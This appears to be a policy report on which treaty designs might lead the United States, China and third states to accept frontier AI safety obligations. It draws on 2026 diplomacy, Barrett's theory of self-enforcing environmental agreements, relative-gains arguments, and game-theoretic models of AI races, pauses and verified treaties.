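# Which features of treaty design could get rival states to accept frontier AI safety obligations

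## What would rival states be agreeing to, and what have they agreed so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A treaty on frontier AI safety would commit states to supervise or restrain the companies and agencies that build such models, for instance by making them report accidents, test models before release or keep them below a certain size. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists. The United States and China, which compete to lead in the technology, talked about its risks several times during the year and agreed on a few light measures. Other governments and the United Nations have asked for more.

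Environmental and trade agreements have used four devices to get reluctant states to join. A side payment gives a state money, goods or a concession on another matter in return for joining. A trade restriction on non-parties limits commerce with states outside the treaty, so that they lose trade by staying out. A minimum-participation clause provides that the treaty binds no one until a set number or share of states has ratified it, so that early joiners do not have to act alone. A financing mechanism is a standing fund or procedure that pays some members' costs of complying.

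A party is a state that has bound itself to a treaty, and a non-party is one that has not. Participation refers to whether states join, compliance to whether parties do what they promised, and depth to how much the treaty requires beyond what they would have done anyway. High participation or compliance means little unless we know the depth, since every state could join and comply with a treaty that requires nothing. Depth also varies between parties to the same treaty. For example, a rule that developers must test their models before release requires much more change from a country whose companies don't do so than from one whose leading companies already do.

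### From notifying a rival to stopping work

The lightest obligation under serious discussion is incident notification, in which one government tells another when an AI system has done serious damage or nearly has. Without a warning, a state might mistake a foreign autonomous program in its power grid for a deliberate attack. Notification doesn't restrict AI development. The main drawback for the notifying state is embarrassment, and that state will usually judge for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report.

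Sharing testing methods would require slightly more of states. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen or break into computer networks, and governments could share techniques for doing this well. A good test for a dangerous ability reveals something about that ability, so security services may want to withhold part of the test. A state that receives a method still has no duty to use it.

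Mandatory evaluation before release would require each party to forbid its developers to release a model that had not passed certain tests. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international body that would certify states rather than companies, by checking whether each government's own regulation meets a common standard. But a developer could still train a model and use it in-house for months, on research or military work, because the rule would apply only to release.

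Security standards are meant to prevent the theft of AI models. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The study was written for developers, but a treaty could adopt its levels. Each rival state has its own reasons to protect its models, but each may also have spies who would prefer the other's models to be unprotected.

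Limits on training compute would restrict development itself. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, and a limit would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposed a ban on training above a trillion trillion (10^24) operations, well below what the leading models of the day had already used. Treaty designers are drawn to compute because chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap meant to hold capability steady has to keep falling.

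The most demanding obligation would be a verified pause, in which the parties stop developing more capable models and each can check that the others have stopped. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for twenty years.

States also have more to gain by cheating on the heavier obligations. A government that hides an incident avoids some embarrassment, but one that secretly continues training after its rival has stopped might gain a lead that the rival cannot make up. Neither side is therefore likely to agree to stop training without some means of verification, whereas a notification agreement can probably do without it.

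### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would open talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks under the Trump administration. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

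US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the talks produced a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw no major breakthroughs in the summit and little detail in the one-page Chinese statement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,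 a remark Reuters recalled in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent then raised expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that he told a New York audience on 10 November that the dialogue should include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be the second-lightest obligation in the range above. This was one side's expectation, and public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not show that the exchange has begun.

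Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's version, but Xinhua mentions no military agreement and nothing about testing. Neither account defines a "major" action or how much a human must do to count as involved. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding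 covers much more military activity, but in vaguer terms.

None of this limits what either country may build. Neither side has announced a procedure for checking the other's conduct, and there is no penalty for a state that keeps quiet about an incident or lets software choose a target. Bessent said the military promise had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two presidents could make it. The promise governs how armed forces use AI but does not restrict the race to develop better models. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department pressed the American advantage in that race by tightening Chinese access to advanced AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new curbs among the threats to the détente.

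Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders would. That seems right, and officials who already talk about incidents would have somewhere to begin if their governments wanted to discuss limits. But the channel is very weak evidence that either government would accept a burdensome obligation, because agreeing to a channel requires so little of them.

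### What other governments have asked for

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the signers promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two states that matter most to a frontier agreement, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

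On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent oversight could provide the checking that every 2026 agreement lacks. For now, his call is a request, with no text for states to accept or refuse and therefore no limits or penalties.

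The G20, to which both rivals belong, has moved in another direction under its American presidency. Before its technology ministers met in North Carolina at the start of September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more weight on public trust and safety, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The ministers adopted the "Carolina Principles". In IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that all 20 countries agreed to the ministers' statement. The principles urge governments to fund research, help bring discoveries to market, encourage adoption, rely on existing rules for each sector where these fit, and add regulation only for novel issues. They require almost no change from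 members. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the ministers that adopting them would not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators, as Gökkoyun (2026) reported in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*.

The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. One of the summit's three themes is "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", as worded in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of leaders' essays. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) There is little sign that binding obligations are under discussion. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and, according to his sources, saw the summit chiefly as a setting for Trump and Xi to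 meet again. Bessent has said little about AI in connection with that meeting, and Reuters expected it to decide tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce. On 4 December a Russian ambassador was still describing disagreements over parts of the draft declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will use it to seek a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he presents Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to Washington, Beijing and the EU. Most of Guterres's year falls within the British presidency, so the G20 looks more likely to attempt something deeper in 2027 than this December. However, the G20 cannot compel its members, and Burnham has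 not said which obligations he has in mind.

### The main rival and third states

The United States and China are each other's main rival. Every other country counts here as a third state, but these states play different roles in AI. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that are essential for manufacturing advanced chips, France has its own AI companies, some countries can offer cheap power and space for data centres, and many will mostly use models that others have built.

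A third state is unlikely to lead the field whatever it does. In deciding whether to join a treaty, it will consider what access to models, chips and investment it would gain, and whether the treaty would protect it from other countries' accidents. The main rival has to consider how joining would affect its position against the one competitor it worries about, and whether that competitor might secretly continue the work the treaty restricts. An offer of cheap computing power could persuade a third state to join but have little effect on the main rival's decision.

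Third states still matter to an agreement between the two leading states, partly because restricted work can move to them, which economists call leakage. Something like it already happens under national export rules. The American chip restrictions of November, for example, also covered data centres abroad where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Both rivals are courting these countries. According to a summary in Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators emphasised the AI partnerships that China formed with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A treaty that offered those governments benefits for joining would have to compete with what they already get from Beijing. If only one rival backed the treaty, the other might well see the offer as recruitment for an opposing bloc.

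France, Canada and Britain are willing at least to talk, but they cannot restrain models that American and Chinese companies build. This also differs from the usual picture of treaty-making, in which willing states try to bring in reluctant ones. Trade restrictions and large payments would need a sponsor with chips, markets or money to use as leverage. The United States has the most leverage over chips, but it spent its 2026 G20 presidency arguing against new oversight bodies.

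## Why do states stay out of treaties from which all would gain?

The economist Scott Barrett developed the standard explanation in the 1990s for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between states. A court can hold a company to a contract, but a state may decline to join a treaty and can usually leave one after giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay in and obey even though nobody can compel it to.

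Getting states to join a treaty is hardest when the benefit of one state's effort reaches everyone. If some states cut a pollutant that spreads around the world, the others get cleaner air whether or not they signed anything. A state may therefore want the treaty to exist but prefer to stay out and free-ride, benefiting from other states' cuts without making its own.

### Ten identical states

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) uses a simple model. Suppose each of ten identical states can either restrain itself or not. A state that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself.

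A state that acts gives up 3.5 and gains only 1 from its own restraint, so it ends up 2.5 worse off than if it had not acted, whatever the others do. Without a treaty, nobody acts and everyone gets 0. If all ten acted, each would receive 10 and give up 3.5, a net gain of 6.5. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

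If some of the states form a treaty, Barrett assumes that its members choose whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that members always keep their promises. Three members who restrained themselves would each gain 3 and lose 3.5, so they would do better without the restraint. Four members would each gain 4 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

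A treaty with four members is stable. If one left, its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, because the other three would stop restraining themselves. No outsider wants to join, since it gets 4 without restraining itself and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member.

A treaty of five isn't stable. Each member gets 1.5 but knows it would get 4 by leaving, because the other four would still benefit from restraint as a group and would carry on. States are also tempted to leave any larger treaty, since a state that leaves saves its cost of 3.5 and gives up only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint. Even in a treaty of all ten, a state that left would go from 6.5 to 9.

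The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members at or above the cost divided by the benefit, here 3.5 divided by 1, rounded up to 4. (If the ratio is a whole number, a treaty of that size only breaks even, and Barrett takes the next number up.) No member can safely free-ride at that size, because the others would stop cooperating if it left. In a larger treaty, a member can leave and free-ride while the others continue to cooperate.

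The treaty of four produces a total gain of 26, out of a possible 65, and the six outsiders receive 24 of the 26. Each state would therefore prefer that four others form the treaty. Because the states are identical, the model does not determine which four will join. Barrett notes that if the states decided one after another, the first six would stay out and leave the last four to join.

### Why large treaties may add little

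Raising the cost of restraint makes the stable treaty larger but reduces what the states can gain from cooperating. The table shows the ten-state example at different costs, with the benefit fixed at 1.

| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
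| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only in the last row, where the world gains 5. In the first row, where cooperation could bring 85, only two take part. Barrett gives a more extreme case, in which the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1. As many as 150 countries could then sustain full cooperation, but each would gain only 1. He concludes that states can sustain full global cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

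A treaty can still have several members and be worthwhile. In the middle row, six states achieve more than half of what all ten could.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the model. In a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett let ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, with costs that rise ever more steeply. The stable treaty then has three members and raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. When one member leaves, the others cut a little less rather than stopping altogether, and this mild punishment deters few departures. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, stable treaties included anywhere from no countries to all of them, so the theory can't predict how many states will join a real treaty. But Barrett repeatedly found that when many states share a problem, treaties with very wide membership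 tend to require little more than states would have done anyway.

### Asking for less to attract more

Restraint in the ten-state example is all or nothing, so a treaty can't ask less of each member in order to attract more members. Harstad (2024) uses a version in which each state chooses how much to do beyond what it would have done on its own, in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory of climate agreements. If the members aim for what is best for them as a group, at most three states join. If each state instead gives the others' interests only a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own during negotiations, members promise less, and the largest stable treaty grows to 1 + 2/*w* members.

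With *w* at two ninths, all ten states can join. If we set Harstad's cost and benefit parameters to 1, each member does 2 units of work. Each member of the ambitious three-state treaty also does 2 units, because it takes only two partners' interests into account. The shallow ten-state treaty therefore produces 20 units in total, compared with 6 under the ambitious one, but the ideal would be 90, or 9 from each state.

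Harstad uses this to explain the path of climate diplomacy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 countries legally binding emissions targets. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each sets its own target. These agreements fit his explanation, but he acknowledges that two are very few data points. He also finds that the broad treaty is better only if there are many important states to attract and few that would join whatever the terms.

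Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* likewise finds that countries often do better to choose the most useful treaty that everyone will join. But Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* points out that members of such a treaty still free-ride, by each doing too little.

Some economists and political scientists doubt that states face this trade-off. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that it comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If eager states can promise a lot and reluctant ones a little, admitting a reluctant state need not reduce what the eager ones do. That seems right where states want different things. The argument is less useful for the ten identical states, since each of them would prefer to promise only a little.

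### Repeated dealings and renegotiation

States deal with each other year after year, so each can make its restraint depend on what the others did before. Suppose all ten agree to restrain themselves every year and to abandon restraint permanently if anyone cheats. A state that cheats would get 9 instead of 6.5 that year and nothing afterwards. A state therefore does better by complying if it values a gain next year at more than about 28 per cent of the same gain now. Game theory's folk theorems generalise this result, showing that any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation. On this view, it is hard to explain why states ever fail to cooperate.

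Barrett replies that the states would not carry out the threat. After a breach, their payoffs would all be 0, and they could all return to 6.5 by agreeing to overlook the breach. Diplomats can always reopen talks, so a state considering cheating would expect them to do so. A punishment is credible only if the punishing states would still want to impose it after a breach.

He therefore looks at a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which a state that cheats must restrain itself for a year while the others do not, and then all resume restraint. During that year, each of the others gets 1 from the cheat's restraint. They would rather cancel the punishment if there are ten states, because full cooperation gives each of them 6.5, or if there are five, because it gives each of them 1.5. They prefer to carry out the punishment only when there are four or fewer states, because full cooperation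 is then worth at most 0.5 each. So repetition leads to the same limit of four states as the one-off treaty.

Geir Asheim and Bjart Holtsmark reached a very different conclusion in *Pareto-efficient climate agreements*, showing that a fully efficient treaty with every state in it can survive renegotiation if states are patient enough. Their result depends on who has to agree before a punishment can be cancelled. Suppose that after a breach only three of the ten states stop complying for a year, while the cheat and the other six comply. The cheat loses 3, which is more than the 2.5 it gained by cheating. Each of the three punishers gets 7 instead of 6.5, so they don't want to cancel the punishment. The six bystanders get only 3.5 and would like to cancel it, but Asheim and Holtsmark apply a weaker test, under which the punishment stands if some states prefer it.

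Barrett had considered partial punishments and rejected them, because he required every state other than the cheat to be content with the punishment. He also found that they fail if those states can pay each other. In the example, the six bystanders would save 3 each if the punishment were cancelled, while the three punishers would lose only 0.5 each, so the bystanders could easily pay the punishers to cancel it. States often trade favours, so Barrett's stricter test seems more realistic to me than the weaker one. Still, the disagreement means that the limit of four doesn't follow from repeated dealings alone.

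Cheating that is hard to detect is a further difficulty. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from leaving will also deter cheating without further measures, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. That holds if the other members detect the cheating immediately. Harstad points out that they will keep doing their part until they detect it, so joining and then cheating can be more tempting than staying out. In his model, members who are better at detecting breaches can sustain deeper commitments.

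### Can larger treaties hold together?

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, attribute the small treaties predicted in this literature to the way economists define stability. Under that definition, a state considering leaving assumes that all the other members will stay. Other theorists assume that any departure destroys the whole treaty. In the ten-state example, a leaver's payoff would then fall from 6.5 to 0, so all ten states would stay. Neither assumption is very realistic.

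An intermediate assumption is that states can foresee who else would leave. Harstad describes a version in which states can leave a treaty but not return. Applied to the ten states, it makes treaties of both four and eight members stable. If one of the eight left, the remaining seven would get 3.5 each, and more would leave until only four remained. The first state to leave would then get 4, less than the 4.5 it had as a member. A treaty of eight produces a total gain of 52 out of 65. A treaty of ten still fails, because a state that left would expect departures to stop once eight members remained, which would give it 8 instead of 6.5.

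In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) also assumes that states have foresight, and lets smaller agreements join together under larger ones. He proves that an agreement covering everyone, once reached, never breaks up. But patient states may not reach it, because they can hold out for a better share of the gains. His model allows states to pay each other without limit, which real governments can't do.

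In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) show that large treaties can form in a model that includes investment and treaty length, which Barrett's model leaves out. Countries in their model both emit pollution and invest in clean technology. The treaty limits emissions but leaves investment to each country, and the members decide how long the treaty lasts.

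A country that has invested heavily in clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others will ask it for deeper cuts. Countries that expect a negotiation therefore invest too little, which economists call the hold-up problem. A long treaty mostly avoids this problem, so the members sign one if every country expected to join does. If one country stays out, the rest may prefer a short treaty so that they can bring it in next time. But they invest less under a short treaty, and the country that stayed out suffers from the extra pollution. It therefore loses more by staying out than it would in Barrett's model.

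This works only if the members would choose to wait. In a very large group, bringing in one absentee may not be worth the lost investment, so the others will sign a long treaty without it. The threat is also weak if technology matters little compared with using less energy. The formulas in Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, can be used to calculate the largest possible treaty, assuming countries value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. A treaty can hold up to 21 members if the marginal costs of investing and of using less energy rise equally steeply, but only four if the cost of investing rises twice as steeply.

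Making the treaty more complete, by also fixing investment or setting its length in advance, brings the limit back to three members. Even under the favourable conditions, states could still settle on a small treaty. Harstad reports that when other researchers changed the order of decisions so that short treaties caused no hold-up problem, treaties were small again. These models show that free-riding doesn't always keep treaties small, but larger treaties depend on what members can credibly do when a state stays out.

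### What the four devices change

In the ten-state example, once at least four others are committed to restraint, a state gains 2.5 by staying out. The first four states could pay a fifth more than 2.5 to join and still benefit, because its restraint is worth 4 to them together. A trade restriction that cost each outsider more than 2.5 would make joining the better choice without any payment. A minimum-participation clause set at ten would leave a state that stayed out with 0 instead of 9, provided the other nine did not go ahead without it. Financing that covered more than 2.5 of a state's costs would bring its own share below 1, so the state would gain from restraint whatever the others did.

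## Is the rivalry over frontier AI the same kind of problem?

No state in the ten-state example cares how well the others do. The United States and China do care, because each could gain from being ahead in AI and fears what the other would do with a lead.

### A shared harm with a prize attached

The small number of contenders should make agreement easier. In the ten-state example, states could credibly threaten to punish a cheater if there were four or fewer of them, and only two states are decisive at the frontier of AI.

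But the threat of punishment works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a one-time event that ends the game. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the version of its model where states choose repeatedly between careful and accelerated development, restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from cooperating then outweigh the one-time gain from accelerating. The threat of later retaliation would therefore lose force as AGI came closer.

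The harm also falls differently. A state in the ten-state example that declines to act loses only a tenth of the benefit it withholds. A state that lost control of a very powerful AI system might suffer the full disaster along with everyone else, so it has a selfish reason for caution that a polluter lacks. The strength of that reason depends on the chance of disaster, which experts disagree about. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 per cent or more.

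Finally, the costs and benefits in Barrett's model stay fixed while the states negotiate. In AI, the size of the lead, the danger and the methods for controlling it could all change before a treaty came into force.

### Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

States that compete for security may judge a deal by their relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Realists in international relations hold that worry about relative gains often prevents cooperation.

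Suppose a treaty is worth 5 to state A and 8 to state B. If each cared only about its own gain, both would sign. But suppose each subtracts 0.7 of its rival's gain. A then values the treaty at 5 minus 5.6, or −0.6, and refuses, even though the treaty would leave it better off. If B pays A 1, the gains become 6 and 7, and both sign. A payment works well here because it raises one side's gain and lowers the other's, which closes the gap by twice the amount paid. If each side subtracts all of its rival's gain, however, no payment can help, because any change that makes the treaty more attractive to one side makes it equally less attractive to the other.

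Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same idea to AI. In their formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down alone loses security, so they conclude that both will race and cut safety to the minimum. The formula comes close to assuming this conclusion, because it counts capability and leaves out disaster. But if the coefficient is 1, two states that slow down equally keep the same gap and lose no security. Even a state that cares only about its relative position could therefore accept an equal slowdown, provided it could be sure that its rival was slowing down too.

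The problem is usually less severe among many states, because if two of ten rivals make a deal, both move ahead of the other eight. Scholars dispute how far this weakens the realist case. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco accuses Duncan Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoid the realist argument. The dispute matters little for Washington and Beijing, since two rivals are the hardest case on either view, but it matters more for third states. American security would hardly suffer if Chile gained more from an AI treaty than the United States did, so the leading states can be more generous to most third states than to each other.

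### When would two rivals pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Its model has two states, on the grounds that so few have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. Each state either races, continuing with ordinary safety measures, or pauses, halting for a time to make development as safe as possible. If a state that raced wins, both face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, but there is no such risk if the winner paused.

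Four variables determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in things such as computing power, research progress and national income.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely, which counts as 1.
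- Uncertainty is described by the authors as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, more of it means that being ahead or moving faster does less to settle who wins.

In a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units), two equal rivals that both pause each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent. By the model's formulas, that gain is worth the added danger only if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does. Above 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced, because it prefers an 18 per cent chance that the careful side wins to the certainty that a reckless one does.

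A lead changes the two states' incentives. With a gap of 0.3, the leader wins 95 per cent of the time if both pause and 82 per cent if only the laggard races, so it pauses whether or not the laggard races. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent, and it races until C reaches about 3.9. These cases cover the four situations that Roussel and colleagues identify.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Where it occurs in the worked case |
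|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal rivals, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals with C above 8.9, or a gap of 0.3 with C above 3.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A gap of 0.3, C below 3.9 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals move from Preemption to Trust when C is about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect.

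The paper's subtitle uses the word "moratorium", but its model covers only a temporary pause, after which one state still wins. The leader is so willing to pause because it expects to be that winner, and a lasting ban would prevent its victory. The model also assumes that each state chooses only once, that there is no secret cheating, and that both states have the same estimate of C. According to the paper, more contenders would probably leave less room for a pause.

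Other models without these features produce a similar pattern. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. At low risk the firms can only race, at high risk racing is no longer stable, and in between either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results concern profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think they might also apply to the United States and China.

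*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler rule for a ban on building superintelligence. If doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent risk of doom is enough for each side to prefer restraint when the other holds back. If doom would be only as bad as winning would be good, the risk must reach 50 per cent. One commenter objected that a leader hoping to escape death from ageing might value winning far more than this suggests.

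Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But the declaration and the institutes required little restraint from anyone, and Washington has since argued against new oversight bodies. Governments may also have come to think that the prize is larger, which would push the other way. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

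### Would the leading state join?

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a treaty that offers the leader less. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other states how the chips were used, or block forbidden uses. An appendix models whether two rival powers would join and comply with a treaty based on such chips.

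Life under the treaty is worth 1 to each state. In the main example, winning the race is worth 1.5, losing is worth 0, and racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. A state that races can therefore expect 1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning. That is better than the treaty only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent.

Once both states have joined the treaty, one that cheats is unlikely to have such good odds if the other notices quickly. If both then race from roughly equal positions, the cheat has about a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.68. Much depends on the response window, the time a state has to act after finding that its rival has secretly broken the agreement.

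Getting the leader to join in the first place is harder. Aarne and Petrie write that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may gain by joining, given plausible values. With the values in their own main example, it would not:

- By racing, the leader can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it would stay out unless the treaty gave it at least 0.08 more.
- The laggard, with a 20 per cent chance, can expect 0.27 from the race. The treaty would improve its position by 0.73.

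The laggard could thus offer the leader a concession, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, and still gain from the treaty, if it had something the leader wanted. If both instead put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, the leader could expect only 0.96 from racing and would join without a concession. The leader starts to prefer joining when it puts the risk at about 17 per cent. So a disagreement of seven percentage points, which is small compared with the spread of expert opinion, can decide whether the leader signs.

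The result is also sensitive to the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states content with what they have and states that want ever more resources, for which they think the value could be anywhere from 2 to 10. At 2, with a 10 per cent risk, the leader would need another 0.44 to join. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the leader's payoff from racing at a 20 per cent risk would rise from 0.96 to 1.01, just enough to keep it out.

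In Roussel and colleagues' analysis, the leading state pauses readily because pausing preserves its lead, but it may need compensation in the analysis by Aarne and Petrie, who assume a treaty that gives both sides the same outcome. Which rival is reluctant therefore depends on the treaty's terms. Freezing American and Chinese capabilities at their current levels would appeal more to whichever state was ahead, while letting the other catch up would appeal more to the one behind.

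Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese developers, argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead can have the opposite effect. With C at 3, equal rivals could both pause, but a laggard facing a gap of 0.3 would race. The model better supports Anthropic's warning that a close contest would push companies to release models without adequate precautions, since equal rivals are also the ones that end up in Preemption when C is low.

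### Is the prize as large as it looks?

The case for racing regardless of what the rival does rests largely on what the winner would gain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view before arguing against it. Supporters of the view believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. They also believe that the rival is racing or soon will. The payoffs might then be 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a state that races alone, with 0 for its rival. With these payoffs, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

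Abraham and colleagues find that a state does best by racing, whatever its rival does, if the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place, exceeds the shared harm from hasty development. For example, suppose racing alone raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent and first place is worth 10 more than second. Even a state that knew its rival would hold back would then race unless the shared harm was above 3. If the rival races, a state in this model should race however great the harm, because it will suffer that harm anyway. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoners' dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

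Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of the payoffs. They cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because it makes catastrophes such as nuclear war more likely, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not be decisive. Against a restrained rival, racing and restraint then both give 3, so racing is no longer the better choice. They say that only the ranking of the numbers matters, but a slightly higher value for racing alone would change that ranking and restore the dilemma. Their argument therefore depends heavily on their doubt that winning would be decisive.

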